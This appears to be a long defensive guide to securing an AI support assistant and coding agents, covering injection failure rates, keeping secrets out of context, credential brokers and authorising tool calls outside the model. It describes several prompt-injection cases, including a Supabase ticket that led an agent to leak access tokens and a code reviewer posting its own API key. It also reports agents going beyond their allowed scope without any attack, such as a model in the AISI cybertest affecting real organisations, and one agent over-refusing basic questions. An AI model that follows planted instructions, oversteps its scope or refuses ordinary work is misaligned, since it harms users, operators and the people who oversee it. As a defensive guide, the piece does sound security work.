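| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
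| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, before safeguards | About 31% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

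How an attack reaches the model can matter more than which model it is. GPT-6 Sol failed about once in 10,000 direct attacks and once in 35 indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. An operator whose agent reads strangers' text should look for the indirect figure, which may not be the headline figure.

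A new version can also get better in one setting and worse in another. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is better than its predecessor at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting them in text that users paste in. The shop's customers paste in emails, so upgrading could leave its assistant more exposed.

Rows from different tests aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 shows 0% on coding and the later Opus 4.8 shows 7.03%, but a reader can't tell from those figures alone whether the newer model got worse or the attack got better. Gray Swan's benchmark allows a fairer comparison because both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, Opus 5's 2.0% would be about 0.13% per attempt.

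A low failure rate can also result from how testers define failure. Leong tested 29 models on 50 wordings of the forged note and first counted a failure only when a model's delete call named the protected directory, which gave an average failure rate of 1.21%. But many models had issued calls to delete the directory that contained it, which on a real computer would normally destroy the protected files too. Counting those calls as failures raised the average to 12.9%.

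A model can score 0% on an attack test simply because it never acts. In another of Leong's tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made none of the forged deletions, but in one version of the set-up it also made none of the 50 deletions the user had authorised. An operator can't judge its resistance from the 0% in that version. Opus 5's 0% in the browser is far more informative, though 129 scenarios without a failure still don't show that the true rate is zero. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

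### Failures without an attacker

A model can also break a limit when nobody is attacking it. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government didn't hear of it until September.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. It was working on its task, but took a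 route that the people who set the task hadn't approved. The same can happen in the shop's customer support, though the rate doesn't carry over because the work is so different.

Models can also fail without an attack. When Leong replaced the forged record with a neutral maintenance note that contained no request, GPT-4.1-mini still called the delete tool in 84 of 150 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79. The other eight models in that test never called it.

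A check on actions should therefore evaluate the proposed action without trying to infer why it was proposed. The shop's refund service returns the same result whether a bad proposal came from a planted instruction, an overeager agent or a misread order number.

### The case for a more resistant model

A model's resistance to attack still matters, and it has improved quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 has since beaten it. Leong also found that later releases from the same company tended to resist the forged notes better. When the system prompt forbade deletion, 12 of 15 models made no forged deletions in 500 trials each, and one older model accounted for 120 of the 132 failures. A rule in the prompt takes almost no effort to write and, on many models, prevents most failures.

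A model that fails less often also makes the other checks work better. If planted instructions reach the shop's assistant 10,000 times a year, a model that follows 5% of them makes 500 bad proposals, while one that follows 0.1% makes 10. The refund service would refuse a claim on another customer's order in either case, but staff can investigate 10 refusals properly and will start to ignore them if there are 500.

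The model's resistance matters most in cases the shop can't write a rule for, such as an unrequested refund on a genuine order or a fraudulent link in a genuine email. A more resistant model would prevent some of these cases, which a check on order numbers wouldn't catch.

One could argue that if attack success rates keep falling, external checks will become unnecessary. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may already have solved prompt injection in the browser, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

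How far to rely on the model depends on how much work and delay a separate check would add. Comparing an order's owner with the logged-in account takes a few lines of code and a database lookup, and its reliability doesn't change when the provider updates the model, so there is little reason to drop it because the model has improved. But a model that is more resistant to manipulation could justify simplifying an elaborate approval process that delays every customer. Operators also tend to give better models more tools and authority, so each remaining failure can do more harm even as failures become rarer.

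### Which jobs to give the model

For some jobs an operator cares about the number of failures, while for others a single failure is enough to do the damage. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year and fails in one out of every 10,000. If a failure is a rude reply, the shop sends about ten apologies a year. If a failure reveals a password from the system prompt, the same formula as before gives a chance above 99.99% that the password gets out during the year, and it can't be made secret again.

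The model is therefore well suited to handling tone and to first-line refusal, where it turns down requests that the shop doesn't allow. It can explain to a customer why her refund is too large to approve automatically, and if she persuades it to approve the refund anyway, the refund service still blocks it. The model is also suited to judgements for which the shop has no simple rule, such as whether a description of a broken kettle is believable or which part of the returns policy covers a gift.

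The model is not suited to access control, because its only evidence of who is asking is text in its context, and anyone who can write to the context can supply such text. Secrecy should not depend on the model either, for the reason the password example shows.

A model can't reliably enforce a spending limit, because the limit applies to a total, such as everything the shop refunds in a day, and the model processes one conversation at a time. Even if the server put the running total into the context, two conversations could get the same figure at the same moment, and the last €50 could be refunded twice. A database can prevent this by making one refund wait until the other is recorded.

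Most real tasks need to be split between the model and other software. In the kettle case, the model can assess the customer's account of the damage and decide whether to propose a refund, while the refund service checks the facts about the order. If the model proposes a refund based on a false account, the shop loses €38.

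## Keeping secrets out of the model's context

Suppose the shop adds two lines to its assistant's system prompt. One contains a code for 25% off any order, which the assistant may offer to customers whose goods arrived damaged. The other contains the password for the order database, because a developer found it quicker to have the model include the password in each lookup request. The developer also adds an instruction never to reveal either.

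Even a rare failure would reveal the password, so it is safer to assume that anything in the context may reach anyone who can read the output or steer the model.

The model's replies reach others besides the customer. Staff read the tickets, the router and the provider handle every reply, and the shop's logs keep copies. Some people who can steer the model never see its replies, but if it can post, send email or call tools, it can still send them a secret. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a case on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researcher Aonan Guan, with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, planted an instruction in a proposed change to a project, and Anthropic's automated code reviewer posted its own API key as a comment. The same attack worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

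A secret can also leak without appearing in any reply. If the discount code were a four-digit number and the assistant truthfully answered questions such as whether the code was above 5,000, each answer could halve the possibilities. Since $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$, fourteen answers would be enough to identify it.

### OWASP's two entries

OWASP, a community project that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its 2025 list for LLM applications. The entry argues that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control, so it shouldn't contain passwords or keys, or be used to decide who may do what. If a leaked prompt causes serious harm, OWASP blames the earlier decision to store a credential there or to leave an authorisation check to the model. It also expects attackers to work out many of the prompt's rules by using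 the product and observing the results, even if they never see the wording.

A prompt can safely state a limit that other software enforces, so one of OWASP's examples is less convincing. In it, a bank chatbot's prompt states a limit of $5,000 in transactions per day, and OWASP says that attackers who learn the limit can exceed it. That would be true only if the limit existed nowhere else. If the bank's payment system enforces it, the bank could publish the figure. For the same reason, the shop can leave the €50 refund limit in its prompt, although OWASP's advice to keep an application's permission structure out of prompts, read literally, would remove it.

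In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition that replaces this entry with a broader one called Hidden Context Exposure. Anyone looking it up should check the date, because OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries, according to Ramdan's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2025), last updated in November 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry covers everything in the context that the user doesn't normally see, including tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and developer instructions. It quotes OWASP's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable".

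The new edition also grades severity, from informational to critical. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives three scenarios that help place a leak on that scale. In the first, an attacker finds an API key in a prompt or tool definition and uses it elsewhere. In the second, the attacker learns the internal label for premium customers and poses as one. In the third, the attacker gets only the tools' names and parameters, which reveal no credential but give later attacks a concrete target. How much this last leak matters depends on what the services behind the tools enforce, since an attacker who knows the exact name of the shop's refund tool must still pass the refund service's checks.

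### How secrets get in

Secrets enter the model's context more often inside material that was included for a good reason than through the few developers who paste a password into a prompt and forget about it.

| Way in | How it could happen at the shop |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A developer pastes in a password to get a tool working |
| Retrieved document | The assistant's search covers a staff handbook that contains a supplier login |
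| Memory | The assistant saves a note about one customer and loads it in another's chat |
| Tool result | An order lookup returns the whole customer record instead of the delivery date |
| Configuration file | A coding agent opens the refund service's settings to see what an option is called |
| Environment variables | A coding agent lists the settings that the operating system passes to programs, which often include keys |
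| Error message | A failed database connection reports the user name and password it tried |

Coding agents face several of these at once because they work on the machines where developers keep their keys. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes how a key usually leaks. A developer asks an agent to connect a program to an outside service, and the agent reads the project's `.env` file, which holds its settings, to find the name of the key. The file also contains the key, which is now in the context and can end up in a test file or in published code. Roleke planted realistic secrets in six projects and asked agents to help set up the projects. Every agent leaked at least one secret in every project on every run.

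Docker also cites the security company GitGuardian, which counted about 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025 and found that AI-assisted code leaked them at roughly twice the usual rate. This doesn't show that agents cause the difference, since people who code with AI may be less experienced or in more of a hurry.

A case from November 2026 combined two of the routes. Udinmwen (2026), in *I leaked secrets*, reports that a coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked material included production passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system. Udinmwen attributes the repetition to a lack of institutional memory, since past warnings had no effect on later sessions.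 A correction typed into one conversation doesn't carry over to the next unless some software adds it. Removing the passwords from the machine would have kept them from leaking in any of the ten sessions.

Secrets also enter the context through the files that people write for agents. Many projects include an instruction file that a coding agent loads at the start of each session, in effect a system prompt that anyone with the code can read. Radware's *The New .env* looked for credentials in such files and found keys for paid services and complete database logins. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the key did not appear in any other documentation. Radware concludes that developers paste a live key there to make the agent work, even in projects that are otherwise careful.

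*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes a less visible leak. Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve a command and choose not to be asked again. If the command contains a password, the saved copy does too. The security company Apiiro linked these saved approvals to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public GitHub repositories.

### Attaching keys after the model has made its call

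The model needs to say which parcel to track, but it doesn't need the key that the parcel company checks. A credential broker is software that holds such keys and adds them to requests once the model has finished its part. Dodds (2026), in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents*, argues for keeping keys out of the context in this way, on the blog of a product that offers the service. For the shop, it would work like this:

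1. The server describes a tracking tool to the model. The description asks for a tracking number and mentions no key.
2. The model outputs a call containing the tracking number.
3. The server checks the call and passes it to the broker.
4. The broker takes the parcel company's key from protected storage, attaches it and sends the request to the one address that the shop has configured for that key.
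5. The broker strips any credentials from the reply, and the server adds the delivery status to the context.

The address in step 4 must be fixed, because if the model could choose it, a planted instruction could make the broker send the key to an attacker's server. The broker also has to run where the agent can't inspect it. This is easy for a support assistant, which can only call the tools it has. But a coding agent can run commands, so a broker under the same user account on the same machine may offer little protection. The GitHub case shows that the agent's own provider key needs the same protection. The shop already keeps its equivalent key in the gateway.

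A model that can't read the payment system's key can still send the broker a request that uses it. The broker doesn't check whether the request is proper, so it can become a confused deputy. The refund service therefore has to keep all its checks.

Keys should have narrow permissions and expire within minutes or hours, with the broker requesting a new one when it needs it. The key for the parcel company, for example, should let the broker read a delivery status but not redirect a parcel. Short-lived keys still need narrow permissions because an automated attacker can do a lot in fifteen minutes. Expiry helps most with secrets that sit unnoticed in old records, where a thief may not find them for months.

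### Filtering documents before ranking them

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, regardless of who is asking.

*Authorization in LLM Applications*, a chapter by Oso, a company that sells permission software, limits each operation to the permissions that the assistant and the user both have and the task requires. For example, when a customer asks about her kettle, the assistant might have permission to read all tickets and the customer to read all of hers, but the task requires only her tickets about the kettle. Oso rejects putting the permission rules in the context for the model to apply.

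The order of the steps matters. Let $D$ be all the shop's tickets, $A_u$ the ones that user $u$ may read, and $\text{top}_k$ the operation that picks the $k$ best matches. The search should compute

$$\text{top}_k(D \cap A_u) \quad \text{rather than} \quad \text{top}_k(D) \cap A_u$$

With the second version and $k = 10$, the ten tickets most similar to "my kettle arrived broken" might all belong to other customers. The filter would remove all ten and return nothing, even though the customer's own ticket ranked fourteenth. Filtering can also reveal that restricted documents exist, because an employee who searches for plans to close a warehouse and gets oddly few results may guess that some were removed.

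Filtering first is straightforward when the shop stores the embeddings and the permissions in one database. It is harder when the documents are in another company's system, and Oso compares three approaches for that case. The assistant can check each document's permissions with that system, which is accurate but slow. The note-taking service Notion allows three requests per second, so checking 100 passages takes over half a minute. The shop can instead copy each document's list of permitted readers and store it with the embedding, but then it has to update the copies whenever someone changes teams or moves a folder. Or it can copy the rules that produce the lists, which leaves less data to synchronise but requires rebuilding the other system's logic.

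A sensible compromise is to filter with the copied lists, rank what remains, and check permissions in the source system for only the five or so passages about to enter the context. This check takes about two seconds at Notion's rate and catches permissions withdrawn since the last update. Ramdan advises building access control into the search from the start, because adding it after indexing the documents is harder.

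### Giving each user a separate context and memory

An assistant's memory consists of notes that software saves from one conversation and adds to the context of a later one. The shop should store these notes under the account that the server identified at login. If the model could choose whose notes to load, anyone able to steer it could read another customer's notes.

Stored answers and summaries need the same care because they can expose one customer's data to another. An operator might save money by reusing the answer to a common question, but the answer to "where is my parcel?" should go only to the customer who asked. Leaks through summaries are harder to spot. If the shop asks a model to condense a month of tickets into tips for the assistant, a tip may include a customer's name or address, which will then appear in every later customer's context.

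Separation also limits how far an attack spreads. A malicious instruction in one customer's notes can affect that customer's later conversations, but in a shared memory it could affect everyone's. OWASP applies the same idea to agents in its 2025 entry. When tasks require different levels of access, it advises using several agents, each with the fewest privileges it needs. The shop could run one assistant for customers and another for its finance staff, with no shared memory.

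### Redacting tool results and logs

Tools tend to return more than the model asked for. The most reliable remedy is to list the fields that may reach the model. When the assistant looks up an order, the server can forward the status, items and delivery date and drop everything else, including fields that programmers add later. This approach follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults and works better than searching the result for likely secrets. A scanner can recognise keys with a distinctive format, but a password such as "bluekettle" looks like ordinary text.

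The server should replace error messages rather than trim them. It can give the model a short code, such as "order lookup unavailable", and keep the details in a log that few people can open.

Keeping secrets from coding agents is harder because a program under test may need working credentials. Developers can give the agent a template that lists setting names without their values, and run the program with test accounts that can't reach real data.

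Logs deserve as much attention as the live conversation, because an agent's log copies whatever was in its context. Credentials in agent logs contributed to a 2026 breach at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, another AI company. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the key opened a store of past agent sessions, mostly from 2025, some of which contained credentials nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems and eventually sent a malicious add-on to as many as 5,000 users.

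Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials compromised, so a redaction tool that caught nearly all secrets could still have left enough for the attack. The credentials also still worked long after most of the sessions had ended. If they had expired after a day, the old logs would have been far less useful to an attacker. The shop should redact secrets before it writes a log entry, delete logs on a schedule, and assume a few secrets will remain in the logs despite both measures.

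### The shop's prompt with both secrets removed

If the database password is in the prompt, the damage from a leak depends on the rest of the design. The order database accepts connections only from named programs, so a customer who obtained the password couldn't use it from home. But an intruder who got into one of those programs could, and the shop would have to change the password everywhere. The discount code has no second barrier, so one customer could post it on a bargain forum and every order would cost 25% less until someone noticed.

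To remove the database password from the model's context, the shop gives the model a lookup tool that takes an order number. The server connects to the database with its own credentials and restricts the search to the logged-in account. The assistant can answer the same questions as before, but its context no longer contains a password it could reveal.

The shop has to control who can redeem a discount, because the assistant is supposed to give the code to some customers, and any of them could pass it on. Moving the code to protected storage wouldn't prevent that. The shop replaces the code with a tool called "offer discount". When the model calls the tool, a discount service checks that the account has a recent order with a damage report and hasn't had a discount this year. The service then takes 25% off the account's next order, up to a fixed amount, and nobody receives a reusable code.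 A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle may still get one discount, but the shop can estimate and budget for that loss.

### What has to stay in the context

A broker can't keep sensitive material out of the context when the model has to work on that material. To handle the customer's complaint about the kettle, the assistant needs to see the complaint and her order, and perhaps her address.

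Two sets of tests suggest that models often misjudge what to pass on. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks that involved publishing. Cyberhaven, which ran the tests, sells data-security products. The agents also had permission to publish externally, so the figure is weak evidence about an assistant that can only reply to one customer. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 51% for agents doing office work, with more capable models leaking more. If that pattern holds, operators can't count on the next model to fix the problem.

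The shop can still control how much data enters the model's context, when it enters, and where the output can go. The assistant doesn't need an address until the conversation turns to delivery, and it may never need the full order history. For some steps it can work with a handle, a label that stands in for the data. Replies go only to the logged-in customer, and email goes only to the address on her account, so if the output includes her own details, she usually knows them already.

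Customers also volunteer secrets, for example by pasting a password into the chat. The server can mask any secret it recognises before the message reaches the model or the log, and suggest that the customer change the password.

### What a confidentiality instruction still achieves

Telling the model to keep its prompt private stops the assistant from reciting its instructions to a customer who asked about delivery times, and makes copying the prompt more work for a competitor. It may also slow an attacker down, though perhaps not by much. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, describes research by the internet-infrastructure company Akamai on more than 170 deployed assistants, which found that an assistant could resist a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal which tools it had, what it would refuse and where its knowledge came from.

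The instruction can also make the model refuse legitimate questions. Okta's *Phishing the agent* reports tests of OpenClaw agents running on different models. Some revealed secrets from their prompts or configuration files, while one became so cautious that it refused to answer even basic questions. A customer who asks whether large refunds need approval should get a straight answer, but an assistant told to hide its rules may not give one.

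The shop can ask the model to keep its context confidential, as long as nothing depends on the model complying. Before each release, someone can read the whole context, including the tool descriptions, as if it were about to be published on the shop's website. Any line whose publication would force the shop to change a password or rewrite a check belongs outside the context.

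## Authorising tool calls outside the model

The shop's refund service refuses a claim on another customer's order, whatever the model proposes. Any tool that can read private data or change something needs a check like this, and the operator usually has to build it. Many agents discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools on separate servers. As Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out, the protocol covers finding a tool, calling it and handling the reply, but defines no component that decides whether a particular call may run.

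### The path of one refund

Suppose the model working on the kettle ticket outputs a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of €38. The shop's software should process the call in seven steps.

1. Parse the call and validate its arguments. The server checks that the tool exists, that the call has exactly the expected fields, that the order number has the right form and that the amount is a positive sum in whole cents. It rejects a malformed call and doesn't guess what the model meant.
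2. Take the customer's identity from the session. The refund tool has no field for a customer, an account or a role. The server attaches the account it identified at login, in a place where the model can't write.
3. Check the policy. The refund service gets the order's owner, price and earlier refunds from the order database, because the model's version of these facts is only text.
4. Refuse by default. If no rule permits the call, or the service can't reach the rules or the database, it pays nothing.
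5. Execute with narrow credentials. The service's key for the payment system can return money to the card that paid, and can't send it anywhere else.
6. Let the backend check again. The payment system refuses to return more than the original payment, which also covers mistakes in the shop's own rules.
7. Log the account, the proposed call, the decision, the version of the rules and the outcome. Refusals belong in the log too, since a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

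Validation has to check what an argument refers to as well as its text. In tests by Leong, an external monitor let agents delete files only inside a given directory. Of 83 attempts to delete files outside it, none succeeded. Thirty-four of these used symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another location, and their paths would have passed a check that only compared text. For the same reason, the refund service should look up the order once and use that record for both the check and the payment.

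### When databases, shells and browsers receive model output

The software behind a tool often treats some text as commands. An order number from the model can contain an SQL injection, just as a visitor's input can, so the server should pass it to the database in a parameterised query. Parameterised queries don't help if the tool accepts whole SQL commands, because the model then writes the code as well as the values. In that case, the main remaining limit is the database account's permissions.

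A shell, the program that runs typed commands, gives some characters a special meaning, so a file name containing them can make the shell run a second command. The server should start the intended program directly and pass the model's values to it as separate arguments. A coding agent that is allowed to write entire commands needs an isolated environment with few files, few credentials and little network access.

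If the shop inserts the assistant's reply into a web page unchanged, the browser could run a script in the reply with the session of whoever opens the page, perhaps a staff member reviewing the ticket. The page should show replies as plain text or allow only a short list of formatting. It should also load images only from the shop's own addresses, because browsers fetch images automatically and an image address in a reply can carry data to an outsider without anyone clicking.

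### The intersection rule

At step 3 the refund service has to consider three separate limits. Let $U$ be the set of calls the user has a right to make, $A$ the calls that the agent's policy permits and $T$ the calls within the scope of the current task. A call should run only if it lies in all three:

$$\text{allowed} = U \cap A \cap T$$

Oso's rule for retrieving documents also applies to every other kind of action. A tool call should go through only if the user's permissions, the assistant's permissions and the current task all allow it. Suppose a customer can cancel her orders in the app, but the assistant has no permission to cancel anything. The assistant then can't cancel an order for her. If the assistant can issue refunds of up to €50, it still can't refund her for a stranger's order, because she has no right to that refund. Both sets of permissions allow a refund on the toaster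 she bought last month, but the call should be refused if her ticket is about a kettle.

The refund service's credentials set a fourth, outer limit. They usually have to cover every customer's payments, so they restrict what a compromised service could do but don't help decide a particular claim. A design that relies on this limit alone is unsafe, because anyone who can steer the agent can use it to do everything the credentials allow.

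### A support ticket that opened private tables

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an AI agent connected to Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases for applications. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the steps. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent. Later, a developer asks the agent in the Cursor code editor to list the latest tickets. The agent connects through Supabase's MCP server with an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security, the database rules that restrict each account to certain rows. Following the ticket's instructions, the agent reads a private table of access tokens and adds the contents to the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

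Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists each party's permissions. The customer's account could only create tickets and messages. The human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to the sensitive tables. The AI agent could run any SQL on any table. It was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used the developer's authority on behalf of a customer who lacked it.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accurately states that no customer had reported a leak of this kind and that the database still enforced row-level security, but those rules exempted the account the agent was using. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had experimented with classifiers. It found that these measures reduced the risk without removing it, and now advises developers never to connect agents to production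 data.

Supabase recommends using read-only mode by default. This mode runs the agent's SQL as a database user that can't write, so the agent in this attack could not have copied the tokens into the ticket. Willison still considers a read-only connection very risky.

Checking the user's rights wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the developer was entitled to read the token table. But the task was to list support tickets, and the call fell outside it. A database account limited to the ticket tables would have blocked the call, however the model behaved.

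### Working out the task's scope

The shop can derive the scope from the ticket, since its server knows which order the ticket concerns. A general office assistant gets a new kind of task every few minutes, so nobody can write rules for each one in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For "summarise my unread emails", the policy might permit reading mail but not sending it. Ordinary code then checks every call, applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that matches no rule.

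Some needs only become clear later. A user might ask the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the agent can't know which tools that takes until it has read the list. The language model may then propose a new policy. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ permits, Progent replaces $P$ with $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. Any update that would permit a new call needs approval, so even if a planted instruction fools the model into proposing a tool for sending mail, the agent can't use it without that approval.

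Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Both tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and automatically approved every policy update that expanded permissions, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first draft of the policy, which cut the rate to 2.5% without any updates. Only 6% of updates expanded permissions, so a careful user wouldn't have many to review.

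The shop would have to change two things before using this design. Progent assumes that the user is honest. If a customer asks for a refund on somebody else's order, the model may draft a policy that permits it, so the shop has to keep its check on the customer's own rights separate. Progent also combines policies by priority. When an operator's standing rule explicitly permits a call, the software never consults the task's policy, so a standing permission for refunds up to €50 would allow a refund on a ticket about a delivery date. The shop would have to check each call against both policies and require both to permit it.

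### Removing forbidden tools from the list

A simpler measure is to hide from the model any tools it may not use. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a comparison that seems to show how much this helps. In it, unauthorised calls occurred in 48.5–68.5% of cases under "prompt-only control", 4.0–37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and 0% when a proxy removed the forbidden tools.

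The figures come from *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026). The models had no access rules in the runs that produced the first, higher range, so the result for prompt rules is 4.0–37.0%. The higher range is easy to misread because the paper's abstract says it occurred even when models had instructions not to use the tools. The methods and results sections show that they had no such instructions.

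Uppala tagged 507 tools by area, such as payments or analytics. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools in that role's areas. Uppala then wrote 200 tasks in which the most tempting tool was a forbidden one. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to process an urgent refund.

| Model | No rules | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
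|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The first two columns are weak evidence about current models, because all three models tested are small or old and the test software forced them to call some tool. In a separate test, Uppala let the models decline and gave them requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list in its prompt, Haiku declined to call a tool in 99% of cases, but Llama declined in only 13%. The zeros in the last column would hold for any model, because a model can't pick a tool that isn't among its options.

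A model can still output the name of a tool that isn't on its list, perhaps because a planted instruction mentions it. Uppala's proxy therefore checks the agent's role again when a call arrives. Cerbos' *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* likewise says that removing a tool affects what the model plans, but something else must still be able to refuse the call because the model isn't an enforcement point.

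Filtering the tool list is not enough for the shop. The assistant needs the refund tool for honest claims, and once the filter allows that tool, it allows it for every order.

### A policy that can only narrow

The proxy that Millstone and colleagues place between an agent and its tools checks the details of each call and its result. It enforces an owner policy, written by whoever is responsible for the data, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever runs a particular agent can add an agent policy within those limits. At the shop, the finance team might permit refunds of up to €50 on a customer's own orders, and the support team might lower that to €30 for a new assistant it doesn't yet trust.

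Every call starts out denied, and only a rule in the owner policy can make it eligible. Either policy can then deny it or hold it for a decision outside the agent, such as human approval. If the call goes ahead, the proxy first narrows the request and then edits the reply, dropping records and fields that the agent may not have. Where both policies say something, the proxy combines them so that both restrictions apply. For a limit $c$ on the number of records, a set $F$ of visible fields and a search condition $q$, with $S$ marking the owner policy and $A$ the agent policy:

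$$c = \min(c_S, c_A), \qquad F = F_S \cap F_A, \qquad q = q_{\text{agent}} \land q_S \land q_A$$

where $q_{\text{agent}}$ is the search the agent asked for. Minimum, intersection and "and" give the same result in any order, so it doesn't matter which rule the software finds first. None of them can produce more than it started with, either, so an extra restriction never widens access. From this Millstone and colleagues prove that everything an agent can do under both policies was already possible under the owner policy alone.

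The proof depends heavily on identity, so the platform has to attach it. An agent with no policy of its own gets everything the owner policy permits, so an agent that could drop its identity would gain access. The proof also doesn't show whether the owner chose sensible limits. If the finance team types €500 by mistake, the proxy will enforce that limit.

Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the proxy. They tested a simplified version with four models and simulated Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. In the main comparison, every agent had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and some also had the proxy. A trial failed if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt rules alone and 0.2%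 with the proxy added. When each family of similar tasks was given equal weight, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

The prompt rules reduced exact disclosures in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules, because the agents had usually already received the data by the time they withheld it from the answer.

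With the proxy, agents completed the requested job in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%. Some of that drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks involved a request that the policy was supposed to refuse or hold, and the scoring counted these as unfinished. Agents completed 90% of trials on the five tasks that needed no intervention by the proxy, but five tasks are too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work. The share of trials that ended both safely and usefully rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

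A few secrets still leaked. In four trials, an agent revealed a protected email address that had never entered its context. It worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched on a hidden email field and learned about its contents from the number of matching records.

Refusals can leak information too. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, returns a reason with each refusal so that the agent can find another way to finish the job, while the proxy reports only that the call failed. The shop can reasonably explain its €50 limit, which isn't secret. But it should give the same answer for an order that belongs to someone else as for one that doesn't exist, or customers could use the assistant to discover valid order numbers.

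### Forty refunds of €50

Suppose a customer buys an oven for €2,000 and asks for €50 back because of a scratch. The order is hers, and the amount is less than she paid and within the limit, so the refund service pays. She then reports another scratch. After forty permitted refunds she has her €2,000 back and still has the oven, although a single claim for that amount would have gone to staff.

Checking each call separately can't prevent this, since each refund is acceptable on its own. Lee and Lee acknowledge the same gap in their own design, where an evaluator with no memory of earlier calls can't detect a forbidden result produced by a series of permitted calls.

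The refund service therefore has to keep running totals. Let $a$ be the amount of the new refund and $R$ the sum already refunded without staff approval. The shop might require all of the following:

$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{order}} + a &\le 50 \\ R_{\text{account, last 30 days}} + a &\le 100 \\ R_{\text{shop, today}} + a &\le 1{,}000 \end{aligned}$$

Staff would decide any claim that exceeds one of these limits. The oven's owner would get her first €50 and then have to convince a member of staff. Somebody with many accounts could get around the second limit but not the third, which would cap the shop's loss at €1,000 a day. Once attackers had used up the daily total, honest customers would also have to wait for staff.

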